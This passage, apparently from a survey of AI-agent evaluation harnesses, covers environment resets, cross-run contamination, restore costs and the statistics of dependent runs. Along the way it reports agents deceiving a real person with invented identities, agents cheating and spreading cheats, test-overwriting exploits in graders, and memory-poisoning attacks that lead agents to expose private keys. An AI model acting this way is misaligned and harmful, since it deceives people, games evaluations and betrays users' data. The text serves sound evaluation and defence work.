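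*HarnessSafe* needs some state to survive within a case, because it tests attacks that an agent stores in one stage and acts on in another. Each run gets its own copy of the case, and separate settings, skills and session history where the software allows it. Only the state named in the case may pass from one stage to the next. The harness also checks protected settings before and after a run. If it finds an unexplained change, it marks the run invalid rather than safe, which would guard against some false reassurance. Separate settings on one computer still isolate runs less well than separate machines.

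Tests in the style of RedTeamCUA combine a virtual desktop with websites that run in containers, so the harness has two systems to restore. If it restores only the desktop, the next agent may still find a hostile post on the forum. (AgentCanary and some other tests carry state over on purpose, which is a different matter.)

How much a missed reset matters depends on how the benchmark defines success. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 11 security benchmarks and found that "attack success" could mean anything from producing forbidden text to changing an outside system. They recommend distinguishing between a manipulated answer, a redirected agent and a verified effect on the system. A verified effect is the best evidence that harm occurred, but if the grader looks only at the final state, it is also the easiest to confuse with an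 effect left over from an earlier run.

### Attack success with and without a cleanup

No published experiment seems to compare a safety benchmark's attack success rates with and without resets between its cases. The closest is another part of the 279-case experiment in *HarnessSafe*, which used Anthropic's Claude Code with the Claude Haiku 4.5 model. In that experiment, 25.8% of attacks succeeded when the stored hostile content stayed in place, compared with 1.8% when the harness removed it just before the later, harmless request that would have triggered it. Both conditions used the same cases, so the 24-point difference is good evidence that the stored content caused most of the harm.

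Zhang and colleagues planted the content in an earlier stage of the same case and designed the later request to bring it back into use, so the 24-point difference isn't an estimate of the effect of accidental contamination. They also chose this combination of model and software because its results left the most room for a cleanup to make a difference. An unrelated email from another case might have no effect, while a leftover forwarding rule could raise the rate by much more. The experiment also doesn't measure false reassurance, because the cleanup removed an attack and didn't restore anything an attack needed.

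### What "10 of 122 runs" can mean

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Even if the runs were connected, that figure is a correct count of what happened in the test, and one confirmed case of an agent inventing identities to deceive a real person is enough to show that such behavior is possible.

Predicting the next run is harder. If the 122 runs had been independent and alike, the 95% interval would be roughly 3 to 13%. But they used seven models, and leftovers on GitHub linked some of the runs. Inflating the variance to account for this widens the interval, but the estimate itself may still not be useful.

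Suppose, for example, that 60 agents ran before any traces existed, and one of them went out of bounds and left public messages. The other 62 agents could read those messages, and nine of them misbehaved. The total is again 10 of 122, or 8.2%. But agents started this behaviour on their own in 1 of 60 runs (1.7%), while those that could read the messages joined in or acted independently in 9 of 62 (14.5%). The combined rate would mislead both a developer who plans to run one isolated agent, for whom 1.7% is the relevant figure, and one who plans to run hundreds on a shared network, who needs something closer to 14.5%.

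The combined rate also depends on how long the runs stay connected. Vaid placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of the agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later, with the same model and problem. An evaluator who stopped after that first round would have reported about a third of the later rate.

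Results of zero need the same care. Five of the models in the AISI test took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. If those runs were independent, the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs) would put the upper limit on their combined rate at about 7%. But if some runs finished before the first public messages appeared, they can't show how the models would have responded to an invitation from another agent. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

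## Resetting the environment between cases

A harness that resets its own systems properly can prevent most of the carryover inside them. Restoring the saved state is only part of a reset, and it can fail if the harness does it too early. When one run after another uses the same copy of the environment, a full reset has six steps:

1. Stop the agent.
2. Wait for its unfinished operations to end, or cancel them and confirm the cancellation.
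3. Score the run.
4. Destroy the environment or restore its specified starting state.
5. Check the restored state.
6. Start the next run.

Step 2 applies to programs the agent left running as well as to queued writes. Benchmarks document this step least. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public papers and documentation of ten benchmarks in August 2026. All ten described, at least in part, how they reset state or deliberately keep it. But for six, the reviewers found no rule on unfinished operations, and for two they found only a partial one. The other two, τ-bench and ToolSandbox, have no background operations to wait for.

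### What goes wrong when steps change places

If the harness restores the database before a pending write takes effect, the write changes the restored copy, as the queued deletion did in the example shop.

Restoring the environment before scoring removes the changes the grader needs to check. The shop has five orders again by the time the grader looks for the deletion, so every agent fails. An evaluator would probably notice if every agent scored zero on a capability benchmark. On a safety benchmark, the same mistake removes the evidence of harm, so every agent scores zero and appears safe.

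The harness must also stop the agent before waiting for the queue to empty. Otherwise it can find the queue empty, move on to scoring and miss a deletion that the agent requests a second later. Programs that the agent started can also request deletions after the agent has stopped, so the harness has to end them too, unless the case asks for one of them to keep running.

Scoring normally comes after the wait for pending deletions to finish, so that the result is final. If the case tests whether something was deleted by the time the agent stopped, the harness should read the state immediately, but it still has to wait before restoring anything. Cancelling a pending deletion is faster than waiting and is acceptable for the next run, but it may be unfair to the current run because the deletion would otherwise have gone through.

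The order matters less if the next run gets a different copy of the environment. A late write then lands in the old copy, where no later run will read it, and the next run can start while the harness is still scoring the previous one. This works only if the copy includes the queue and everything else the write passes through. For this reason, most of the methods below replace the environment instead of repairing it.

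### Rebuilding a database in memory

τ-bench has the simplest reset. Its store is a set of records in the harness's own memory, and the agent's tools are Python functions that finish each change before they return. To reset the store, the harness loads the original records again. This takes almost no time and covers everything the tools can alter.

The usual mistake is to load the records once and pass the same object to every run, so that the "new" database contains edits from earlier runs. τ-bench's loader avoids this. ToolSandbox, which tests agents on simulated phone-style tools, also keeps its state in memory, but some of its tools call outside services, which rebuilding the local state does not reset. The larger drawback of keeping state in memory is that the benchmark is less realistic, because it has no real web server, background jobs or caches.

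### Setup and teardown hooks

Some benchmarks, such as WorkArena, run on software that a company hosts, so the evaluator can't copy or restore the server. WorkArena's cases run on instances of ServiceNow's office software, and each case has its own setup and cleanup code. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe a setup method that typically logs in, creates any records the case needs and opens the starting page. A teardown method later removes what the case created.

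These hooks use few resources, but someone has to write them for every kind of case, and they can miss unexpected changes. If the harness crashes before the run ends, the teardown never happens and the records stay. A setup method that begins by deleting anything left from a previous attempt would give some protection.

*SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of customer-management work on Salesforce, uses downloaded configuration files that describe the initial state of the test organisation. After each run, the harness reverts the files that the agent was expected to change. This can undo a wrong value in one of those files, which a hook that only deletes new records would miss, but it leaves changes to settings unrelated to the case in place. Agents that run in parallel get separate environments, so an overlooked change would affect only later runs in the same environment.

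### Separate namespaces on one service

An evaluator who controls a service but can't host many copies of it can give each run its own namespace, so that the service stores each run's data under a different label. The harness doesn't need to restore anything because each run starts with a fresh set of records. A late write from an earlier run goes to that run's label, as in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment.

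Namespaces separate only the data labelled with them. A shop might keep separate orders for each run but share one search index, one set of administrator settings and one limit on requests per minute. Credentials also need to be separate, because an agent that can query the database directly or log in as the administrator of the whole site can read every namespace. Namespaces therefore work better for agents that act as ordinary customers than for agents meant to administer or attack the application.

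### A new container for each case

SWE-bench has a separate image for each case, built for Docker, the most widely used system for running containers. The image is read-only and holds the repository and the software it depends on. When the harness starts a container from the image, everything the agent writes goes into a layer on top. Deleting the container deletes that layer, including changed files, installed packages and any commits the agent made, and ends every program inside, including leftover servers.

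Restarting a container from a saved Docker image doesn't reset folders that the container shares with the host machine, such as the grader's output folder, or services that several containers can reach. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a restart takes 1 to 10 seconds. Making a separate working copy with git takes only 0.1 to 1 second, but it restores only the files in the repository. Some agent systems use git to rewind a repository during a run, but Dong and colleagues point out that programs still running at that point keep data from the old files in memory.

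### Reverting a virtual machine

Desktop benchmarks need more than a container usually offers, because the agent may change anything from the wallpaper to the operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, so a snapshot of one covers its disk, settings, accounts and applications. OSWorld, a widely used desktop benchmark, reverts its virtual machine to a specified snapshot before each case and then applies that case's setup. Reverting to the snapshot does not reset services outside the machine.

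*CUA-Gym* (2026) trained agents on a pool of 2,000 OSWorld machines. A router chose an idle machine and restored the case's snapshot before the run, then reset the machine to a clean snapshot afterward so that it never waited in the pool with an agent's programs still on it. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) gave each OSWorld case its own cloud machine. Each controlling computer ran 40 of these machines at once, and four controlling computers completed ten passes of 361 cases in just under 16 hours. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark on older office software, builds a fresh Windows machine for every run and records the relevant state before the agent starts and after it stops.

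How long a reset takes depends mostly on what the snapshot contains. A disk snapshot holds files but no running programs, so the machine has to boot, which takes 2 to 5 minutes in *Gym-Anything* (2026), a system for turning ordinary software into test environments. A full snapshot also holds the machine's memory and processor state, and the same system restores one in about 3 seconds, with windows open and services running.

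*Gym-Anything* also saves snapshots of its environments after installing the software, after configuring it, and after preparing the individual case. Every case for the same software can start from either of the first two snapshots. The third can be used for only one case and takes extra storage, but it lets repeated attempts at that case start immediately and from exactly the same state, whereas a setup script that runs each time may fail or finish slightly differently. If the snapshot captures a faulty setup, every attempt starts with that fault.

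### Saving programs along with files

A case may need a program that is already running, such as a database server halfway through a long job. A full machine snapshot can preserve it, though not always perfectly. *OS-Wizard* (2026), which trains agents on specialist software, found that the state of one virtual graphics device didn't restore reliably. Running the machines without that device moved the desktop image into ordinary memory, where the snapshot captured it.

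For containers, the usual tool is CRIU, which freezes a running Linux program, writes its memory, open files and processor registers to disk, and can later rebuild the program from those files. According to *XMPIaaS* (2026), a paper on moving parallel programs between cloud machines, CRIU handles pipes and network connections, but without special plug-ins it can't save state held inside hardware devices or some parts of the kernel. A case that depends on such a device may need a fresh start instead of restoring a checkpoint.

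*SWE-Residual* used CRIU for its Terminal-Bench starting states, some of which had a virtual machine running inside the container. After restoring these states, it confirmed that the virtual machine and the services the case needed still worked.

A harness must restore the files and the running programs to the same moment. Restoring only the files leaves a running program with data in memory that is no longer on the disk, while a program restored without its files resumes among files that have since changed. Dong and colleagues therefore switch the files before resuming the program, which could otherwise read or write the wrong version. *Planarian* (2026) also pairs a CRIU checkpoint with a snapshot of the files.

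Dong and colleagues' system restores a checkpoint in 1.86 milliseconds on average because it copies little data. In their tests, about 12% of a program's memory and 0.005% of the file data changed between agent actions. The system freezes the current layer of files and puts a new one on top. It also keeps a frozen copy of the program in memory, from which it can start others.

Few benchmarks need that speed. It matters for search methods that repeatedly rewind an agent within one case, where saving and restoring took 39 to 51% of the total time on older systems and 1 to 2% on the new one. CRIU also slows these methods because the first checkpoint after any restore must be a full one, a limitation that *Planarian* works around. This limitation doesn't affect a benchmark that restores one saved state before every run, because it never makes another checkpoint.

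*Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that no agent checkpoint covers effects on outside systems. For example, a restored email program may resend a message it sent after the checkpoint was taken.

### Clones that share a disk

Copying a whole disk for every run is slow and takes a lot of space. With *copy-on-write*, all the clones read from one base image, and the system separately stores only the parts that each clone changes. To reset a clone, the harness discards that clone's changes. The base image must stay unchanged while clones are using it, because writing to it would alter or break all of them.

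Copy-on-write saves a lot of disk space on macOS, where disk images are big. The benchmark macOSArena copies a 40 GB disk for each container, so 20 copies take 800 GB. In *MacAgentBench*, the copies share one image and each adds about 1 GB. Copy-on-write also lets *Gym-Anything* run more than 400 environments in parallel. *TClone* (2026) applies it to the memory of live desktops as well, so an agent can branch from a desktop in use without first saving all of it.

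These restore times come from different machines and workloads, so only the large differences mean much:

| What the harness restores | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files, using git | 0.1–1 s | Dong and colleagues |
| Container from a saved Docker image | 1–10 s | Dong and colleagues |
| Files and programs in E2B, a commercial sandbox | 0.4 s | Dong and colleagues |
| Full virtual machine, including memory | about 3 s | *Gym-Anything* |
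| Virtual machine disk, followed by a reboot | 2–5 min | *Gym-Anything* |
| macOS, copy-on-write clone | 30 s | *MacAgentBench* |
| macOS, full copy of a 40 GB disk | 5 min | *MacAgentBench* |
| macOS on a rented physical Mac (macOSWorld) | 15 min | *MacAgentBench* |

How much a reset slows an evaluation also depends on how long the agent works on each case. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, an attempt at an OSWorld case with GPT-5 took 891 seconds on average, or about 15 minutes. A 3-second reset adds 0.3% to that, a 5-minute reset adds a third, and a 15-minute reset doubles it. An evaluator with a spare machine can avoid most of the delay by preparing the next environment while the agent works in the current one.

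### The cost of resetting WebArena for every case

WebArena is the best-known benchmark that doesn't reset its environment between cases. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a review by Zhu and colleagues as reporting that WebArena clears the state of its sites between runs. "Runs" must mean complete passes through the benchmark, since the project's instructions call for only one reset per pass.

The automatic reset in *AgentLab* takes about 5 minutes. Running it before each of the 812 cases would take about 68 hours if the cases ran one after another. With 20 copies of the sites, each copy would need at most 41 resets, which would take about 3.4 hours. Resetting once per agent takes only 5 minutes, which is probably why evaluators chose it.

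The comparison omits that one shared copy can handle only 2 to 4 cases at a time, so using many copies can be faster even with a reset before every case. Suppose an agent needs 5 minutes per case. Running 812 cases four at a time on one shared copy takes 203 rounds of 5 minutes, or about 17 hours. Running them on 20 copies takes 41 rounds of 10 minutes, including resets, or just under 7 hours.

Running one evaluation across several copies of the environment needs far more hardware. Twenty full copies of the original shop and forum alone would take about 4.5 TB, or about 430 GB with the smaller versions ServiceNow later released. *AgentLab* also doesn't support this setup, so the evaluator would have to write the code for it.

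A compromise that takes less work is to restore only the site that a case used, and only if the agent changed something. The harness would have to detect changes from the requests the agent sent to the site, since even an agent that only has to look up a price may click the wrong button.

### Faster copies with WebServ

*WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the resources needed to run separate copies of the environment. It is designed for training web agents by trial and error, which takes huge numbers of runs. Existing training systems let several agents interfere with one another on a shared server, so WEBSERV gives each agent its own browser and web server.

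The servers run in Incus, a container system that can use block-level copy-on-write, which copies only the disk blocks that change. Docker's usual storage copies whole files, so changing one record in a database file of several gigabytes means copying the entire file. Incus can run the existing WebArena sites without modification and can clone a site while it is running.

Lu and colleagues describe starting and resetting a browser and server pair as taking less than a second. Their own measurement for the WebArena shop is a little slower:

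| WebArena shop, per copy | WebServ | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 1.78 s | 8.96 s |
| Storage | 28 MiB | 6.78 GiB |
| Memory | 1.74 GiB | 1.63 GiB |

The reported start times are averages over the last eight of ten consecutive container launches, so the disk cache was already warm. This makes both systems look faster than they would with a cold cache. Elsewhere, the paper reports that an ordinary shop container takes about a minute to start.

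WebServ saves mostly storage, needing about 5.5 GiB for 200 copies instead of 1.3 TiB. Memory use hardly changes, at roughly 350 GiB. Lu and colleagues ran more than 200 copies on one large rented server. At 1.78 seconds each, 812 launches in sequence would take 24 minutes, while the same number of normal WebArena resets would take 68 hours. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the normal reset restores all the sites and this launch covers only the shop. But many cases use only one site, so time is no longer a good reason to skip the reset.

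The paper doesn't show how much clean starts change scores. The same models did better with WebServ than with the original WebArena setup, and GPT-4o rose from 10.0% to 43.3% on the code-hosting site. But WebServ also gives agents a clearer description of each page and waits for pages to finish loading. When Lu and colleagues removed only the visual cues from that description, GPT-4o fell to 23.3%, so the interface accounts for much of the gain.

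### Fresh copies for the grader

Even a perfect reset between cases doesn't stop a grader's tests from interfering with one another within a case. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) reports an example in Terminal-Bench. One case asks for a program that works in both Python and C. The original grader runs the Python side first and then the compiled C side in the same environment, so the Python side can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. A submission that does this passes even if its C side prints nothing.

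This loophole exists because graders have to run the agent's code, and that code can do anything the test environment permits. SWE-bench applies the agent's changes in a fresh container before testing, which discards anything else the agent did to its machine, but the tests still run in the same container as the agent's code. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tests in the container where the agent worked.

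Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, which gives each test its own environment. After the agent's environment stops, SplitBench collects the files the agent changed in the folders that the case specifies and puts them into a clean copy of the original environment. It does any slow preparation that every test needs, such as compiling the program, once and saves the result as a snapshot. Each test starts from its own copy of the snapshot, which SplitBench destroys afterwards. In the Terminal-Bench example, the Python side can still overwrite the compiled program, but only in a copy that the C test never uses. SplitBench keeps the expected answers outside all the copies.

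Tests that the original benchmark runs with a single command still share a copy, so they could affect one another. Separating them would mean starting a container for each small test, and there may be thousands.

For ordinary submissions, the change makes little difference to the verdict. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 cases from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and graded 1,374 attempts both ways. The two graders agreed on all but 18 attempts (98.7%). The disagreements came from crashed tests that the original grader counted as passes, test files that the agent had changed, and one program with unreliable timing. None came from one test altering the next. At least on these two benchmarks, interference between tests therefore seems to be less a common accident than something an agent could exploit to cheat.

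SplitBench can't yet grade cases whose result is a running program, because it copies only files into the grading environment. If a case asks the agent to set up a web server and leave it running, the server is lost. SplitBench leaves out three Terminal-Bench cases for this reason. A checkpoint that included live programs would preserve the server, but it would also carry over every other program the agent had left running, which the fresh copy is meant to prevent.

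### Robots

A physical robot and its surroundings can't be restored from a snapshot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that write programs for robots and other equipment, uses the example of a robot arm putting a coffee pot on a stove. In a simulator, the agent can rerun its program from fifty starting positions, and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices) can reproduce each one. With a real arm, every attempt takes robot time, and someone has to put the pot back afterwards.

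Assistants who reset a robot's workspace by hand won't put a pot back in exactly the same place each time. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time when the pot is within a centimetre of its mark and 50% of the time otherwise. It scores 88% if a careful assistant gets the pot that close in 95% of resets, but only 74% if a hurried assistant does so in 60%. Readers can't account for this 14-point difference if the laboratory doesn't report how accurately it placed the pot.

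In robot tests, some physical state can't be reset. Grippers wear, motors warm up, batteries run down and pots get dented. If a laboratory tests one program all morning and another all afternoon, it can't separate the difference between the programs from the changes in the equipment. Running the trials in random order spreads those changes over both programs. It also helps if the person who resets the scene doesn't know which program runs next, since they might otherwise put the pot in a slightly easier position for the program they favor.

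Before each attempt, a camera can compare the scene with a reference picture, and the evaluator can have the assistant reposition the pot if it is outside a set tolerance. Leaving that judgement to a vision model is risky for now. Li and colleagues cite a test of thirteen such models as judges of whether a robot had succeeded at handling an object. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Judging whether a pot is back on its mark may be easier, but an evaluator should measure a model's accuracy on that task before relying on it.

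The robot can also put the pot back, which saves the assistant's time and lets tests run overnight. But the program under test shouldn't do the resetting, because a program that handles the pot badly would leave itself harder starting positions, and its score would count the same weakness twice.

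## Tests that carry state over on purpose

All these resets are meant for evaluators who want each case to begin clean, but many deployed agents carry state over from earlier work. A coding assistant may remember a project's conventions for weeks, and a support agent may take over a complaint that others have already handled. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) object that evaluators still usually test agents as if every job were their first. Checking one task at a time is enough if an agent forgets everything after each task, but when it keeps notes, passwords and unfinished commitments, some failures appear only over more than one session. A login token that the user meant to be temporary may still work months later, or the agent may give an old summary more weight than newer evidence.

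*SWE-Residual* found that inherited work can cause similar trouble when agents take over failed attempts. Qin and colleagues also saw this in research agents that carried on from one problem to the next. The agents sometimes applied a lesson from an earlier problem too broadly and considered only solutions that fitted it. This would not have shown up if each problem had started in a new session.

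Resets can also remove useful state. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data-analysis jobs, tried resetting the code environment once partway through. Accuracy on the remaining turns rose in tasks where the agent had scored poorly without a reset and fell in tasks where it had scored well. Some of this pattern would appear even if the reset did nothing, because the paper grouped tasks by their scores without a reset, and unusually low or high scores tend to move toward the average on a second run.

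### Specifying what carries over

The objection is a good reason to build cases with several sessions, but it doesn't justify skipping the reset between cases. An agent near the end of a WebArena pass works on sites that earlier tasks have changed, but nobody chose those changes, and the next agent will face different ones. To test persistence properly, an evaluator should specify what carries over, make it reproducible and confine it to one case.

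The state develops as Sⱼ = F(qⱼ, Sⱼ₋₁), as in accidental contamination, but here j counts sessions within a single case. The sessions run in a fixed order, and each case starts from its own S₀. Two agents may reach session 3 in different states because they took different notes. This difference is a legitimate part of the result, since both agents started from the same state and their own actions led to the later ones.

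For each case, the harness in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) creates an empty memory store, feeds in the sessions in their original order and then asks questions about them. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), which tests personal assistants, carries over the state of the applications as well as the memory. Its controlled runs switch off the agent's built-in memory tools and include an instruction not to keep notes in workspace files. The agent could ignore that instruction, so checking the files between sessions would be a sensible addition.

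The evaluator can also schedule events between sessions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, recommends including interruptions, expiring credentials, delayed outcomes and tasks that the agent should cancel. If a password expires after session 2 in every run, all agents face the same difficulty, which they wouldn't if the server could revoke it at any time.

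A benchmark can test agents both with and without carried-over state. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) measures how much agents gain from *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code for particular jobs. Its main results come from runs with memory off, so that the three repeats of each condition are exchangeable and any gain comes from the skill. It separately reports runs with memory on. To keep memory off, the rules require a new session, working folder and memory namespace for each run, because some agent software loads project notes automatically. Runs may share the credentials for reaching the model.

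### Delayed attacks in AgentCanary

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models against attacks, some with delayed effects. Each case runs in a temporary container, which the harness fills with the emails, files, accounts and memory entries the case needs. The container's state persists across the stages or sessions of a case, and the harness resets the environment before the next case. If it also reset the container between the sessions of an attack, the planted instruction would disappear and every agent would look safe.

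In 104 cases, Li and colleagues poison the agent's memory before the test starts. A hidden rule in that memory links an ordinary phrase, such as "my standard performance testing procedure", to a harmful action, such as exposing a private key. The user then makes a normal request that contains the phrase. In another 77 cases, the attack has to get the agent to plant the harmful state itself, by saving a bad memory or installing a malicious skill in an early session. A harmless-looking request in a later session then triggers the damage. Experts wrote 31 of these 77 cases, and an attack agent generated the other 46.

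Prewritten memory gives every agent the same state, but it can't show whether the agent would have saved the bad rule in the first place. In a chain, an agent that refuses at the first step may never face the later request, so its good score says little about how it would treat poisoned memory from another source. The results for two models show why both designs are useful:

| Model | Unsafe outcomes, poisoned memory | Unsafe outcomes, multi-session chains |
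|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.5% | 27.3% |
| Average of twelve models | 42% | 51% |

By comparison, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other outside content averaged only 9%. Testing only those attacks would have made the agents look much safer. But the attacks also differ in wording and goals, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone. Openly malicious requests in a single session are a closer comparison for the chains, because they reach the agent through the same channel and supplied the material for the 46 generated chains. They averaged 35%. Spreading an attack over several sessions therefore seems to help the attacker, although the 31 expert-written chains had no single-session counterparts. Claude Opus 4.6 graded every run, including its own, so its lead over the other models is a little less certain.

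### AlphaDiana's isolated and shared modes

AlphaDiana, the measurement system by Zhou and colleagues, lets the evaluator choose between isolated and shared sessions. In isolated mode, concurrent attempts get separate sessions where the software supports this, and the harness resets a session before reusing it. With strict isolation, the whole run stops if a sandbox fails to start or the pool of sandboxes is incomplete. Stopping can waste time, but continuing might put two attempts in the same sandbox without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

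In shared mode, later attempts can inherit state from earlier ones. The evaluator controls files and memory separately, so an agent can keep its notes while its working folder starts empty. Attempts run one at a time because, if two ran at once, what each found in memory would depend on which had written first, and that order could change between runs.

Shared mode also disables automatic retries for attempts that update memory, because a retry would start with the failed attempt's notes. Suppose an agent working through a linked sequence of 30 mathematics problems loses its connection on problem 12, just after saving a note. If the harness retried, the agent would carry notes from two tries at problem 12 into problems 13 to 30, instead of notes from one. The harness can retry isolated attempts from a clean start, and *SWE-Residual* likewise restarts an interrupted run from an independent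 copy of its starting state.

Even with retries disabled, problem 13 still starts with whatever the failed attempt wrote. The safest response is to discard the sequence and start again, but this takes a lot of computation when sequences are long. If each problem has a 2% chance of a technical failure, only about 55% of 30-problem sequences finish without one. Saving a snapshot before each problem would take less computation, because the harness could restore the state from before the failed attempt, provided that the snapshot includes everything the attempt changed.

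Zhou and colleagues also tried a memory that attempts could read but not change. They built it on AIME 25, the previous year's competition, and froze it before testing Qwen3.5-27B on AIME 26. This design avoids the retry problem because attempts can't affect each other through memory. Scores rose with OpenCode and fell with the other two agent harnesses, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw, as they had with a memory that kept growing. Unlike the ordinary runs, these runs included instructions to use the memory, which may account for part of the change in scores. Testing with a frozen memory can show whether a particular set of notes is useful, but not whether an agent's notes get worse over time.

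### When one user's clarification changes another's answer

Some companies give a whole team one agent with a shared memory. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when that agent reuses something that was true for only one person. For example, a user asks how many patients a hospital admitted last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and stores the exchange. Another user then asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the count for the past 12 months with no warning.

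Yang and colleagues call this *unintentional cross-user contamination*. It is a fault in the deployed system that the test reproduces on purpose, so it isn't state contamination of the benchmark. They wrote 34 conventions like the one about "last year", each reasonable for the user who introduced it, and paired each with up to three later requests from someone else. GPT-4o handled every later request both with and without the first user's exchange in the shared state. They ran three trials of each pair, and in the hospital tests the harness reset the memory between trials.

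The hospital agent wrote code to query two databases of patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU, and stored past questions with the code that answered them. The other agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where it could see everyone's earlier conversations. The three types of convention were semantic, which changed the meaning of a term; transformation, which changed how the agent processed or presented a result, such as by rounding it; and procedural, which changed the agent's method, such as by counting each patient only once.

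| Setting | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall | Overall with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 6% |

The percentages are the share of later requests that went wrong because of the first user's exchange. Yang and colleagues kept only later requests that the agent could handle correctly without that exchange. GPT-4o would therefore have scored close to 100% on these requests in a benchmark that cleared the memory between users, which strongly supports the objection to testing only from clean starts.

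The rates don't measure how often such errors happen in real offices. Yang and colleagues chose pairs of requests that would clash. For each question, the hospital agent retrieved four of the five entries in its memory, so it was almost certain to see the first user's convention. With thousands of entries, it might retrieve that convention much less often.

The defence uses a language model to rewrite each exchange before the agent stores it. The rewriter keeps the general task and removes personal conventions, or stores nothing if it can't separate them. This worked well on Slack, where the conventions existed only as text. In the hospital tests, the rewriter removed the convention from the question but left it in the stored code. For example, one user asked for only the size of the change in a patient's respiration, and the saved code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The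 rewriter deleted the user's instruction, but the agent gave a wrong answer when it reused the code for a later user who wanted the last reading minus the first.

A rounding rule may sit in one line of code, where a better filter could find it, but a procedural convention can shape the whole program. The defence reduced the rate for procedural conventions only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU. On eICU, almost all the failures without the defence were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures, which a user would notice.

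### Counting sequences instead of sessions

When a test links sessions by design, the whole sequence is one observation. Suppose a case has five sessions, and the evaluator repeats it 20 times, each time restoring the initial state and running all five. This produces 100 session results but only 20 independent observations, because later sessions depend on earlier ones in the same repetition.

If 60 of the 100 sessions succeed and the evaluator treats them as independent, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points and the 95% interval is about 50 to 70%. But an early mistake may make every later session in the same repetition fail. If all five sessions in a repetition always succeed or fail together, the standard error is 11 points and the interval is about 39 to 81%. If the correlation between sessions in a repetition is 0.5, the standard error after adjusting for variance inflation is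 8.5 points.

The evaluator can calculate the standard error without knowing the correlation. They average the five results within each repetition, then divide the standard deviation of the 20 averages by √20. *DuplexLedger* (2026), a benchmark of memory in speech agents, similarly reduces the results of the six memory questions in each session to one figure before averaging over sessions, because it doesn't treat questions from the same session as independent.

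Comparing results from the 20 first sessions with those from the 20 fifth sessions can still show whether the agent gets worse, although the fifth request may be harder. If the requests make sense on their own, running each from a clean start would help separate the two explanations.

Each repetition of a multi-session case has to start from the first session. Suppose an agent writes a wrong note in session 2 in 30% of repetitions, and session 5 fails whenever that note exists and succeeds otherwise. The true success rate for session 5 is 70%. An evaluator who saves the state after session 3 of one repetition and reruns the last two sessions 20 times will get a rate of either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the saved state contains the wrong note. Those reruns can help diagnose a failure, but they don't estimate the agent's performance on the full case because they all start from the same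 history.

In one of their memory tests, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 30 problems four times, starting each run with an empty memory and keeping it until the end. Because attempts within a run share a memory, the 120 attempts give only four independent observations. All four runs also used the same order, so later problems always came with more accumulated memory, and differences in score between earlier and later problems could come from either the memory or the difficulty of the problems.

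An evaluator who can run 100 sessions could repeat one five-session case 20 times to learn more about how reliably the agent handles that case, or run 20 different five-session cases once each to learn more about how it handles long jobs in general.

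## Checking and reporting that cases were independent

Scores alone don't show whether the cases were independent, so the evaluator has to check. Software developers have long had the same problem with test suites, which are collections of short programs that check other code. One test can leave behind a file or setting that affects the next one's result. Developers usually check for this by running a test alone on a clean system, running it again after other tests, and comparing the results.

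*Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) gives the standard names for what this comparison can find. A *victim* passes alone but fails after another test, called a *polluter*. In the example shop, the case that counts the orders is a victim, and the case that deletes order 5 is its polluter. A *brittle* test fails alone but passes after another test, called a *state-setter*. A coding case is brittle if an agent can solve it only because an earlier run installed a missing library.

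### Order-dependent tests in ordinary software

In *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 96 order-dependent tests reported in five bug-tracking systems. The dependence came to light only when a user or a tool changed the order in which the tests ran. At least 82% of the cases could be reproduced with no more than two tests, including the affected test itself.

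In 94 of the 96, the test failed in the new order although it should have passed. The other two hid a real bug in an Apache library for three years, because earlier tests happened to set a value that the library should have set itself.

Developers changed code to deal with only 38 of the 96. For 28 of those, they set a fixed order for running the tests, much as BrowserGym's dependency graph does for WebArena. For another 49 of the 96, they added a comment describing the dependence.

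Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of searching for these tests in four programs, which had 4,176 human-written tests between them:

| Search method | Order-dependent tests found |
|---|---|
| Reverse the usual order once | 21 |
| Run each test alone | 23 |
| 10 random orders | 21 |
| 100 random orders | 24 |
| 1,000 random orders | 29 |

The 1,000 random orders found every test that the other methods found, plus four that change their result only when three tests run in a particular sequence. A few shuffles are therefore a useful check but weak evidence of independence. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) similarly found that ten reruns detected at most about 54% of the order-dependent tests on average, and that it took 31 random orders to be 95% sure that a given test was not order-dependent.

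### Why agents are harder to check

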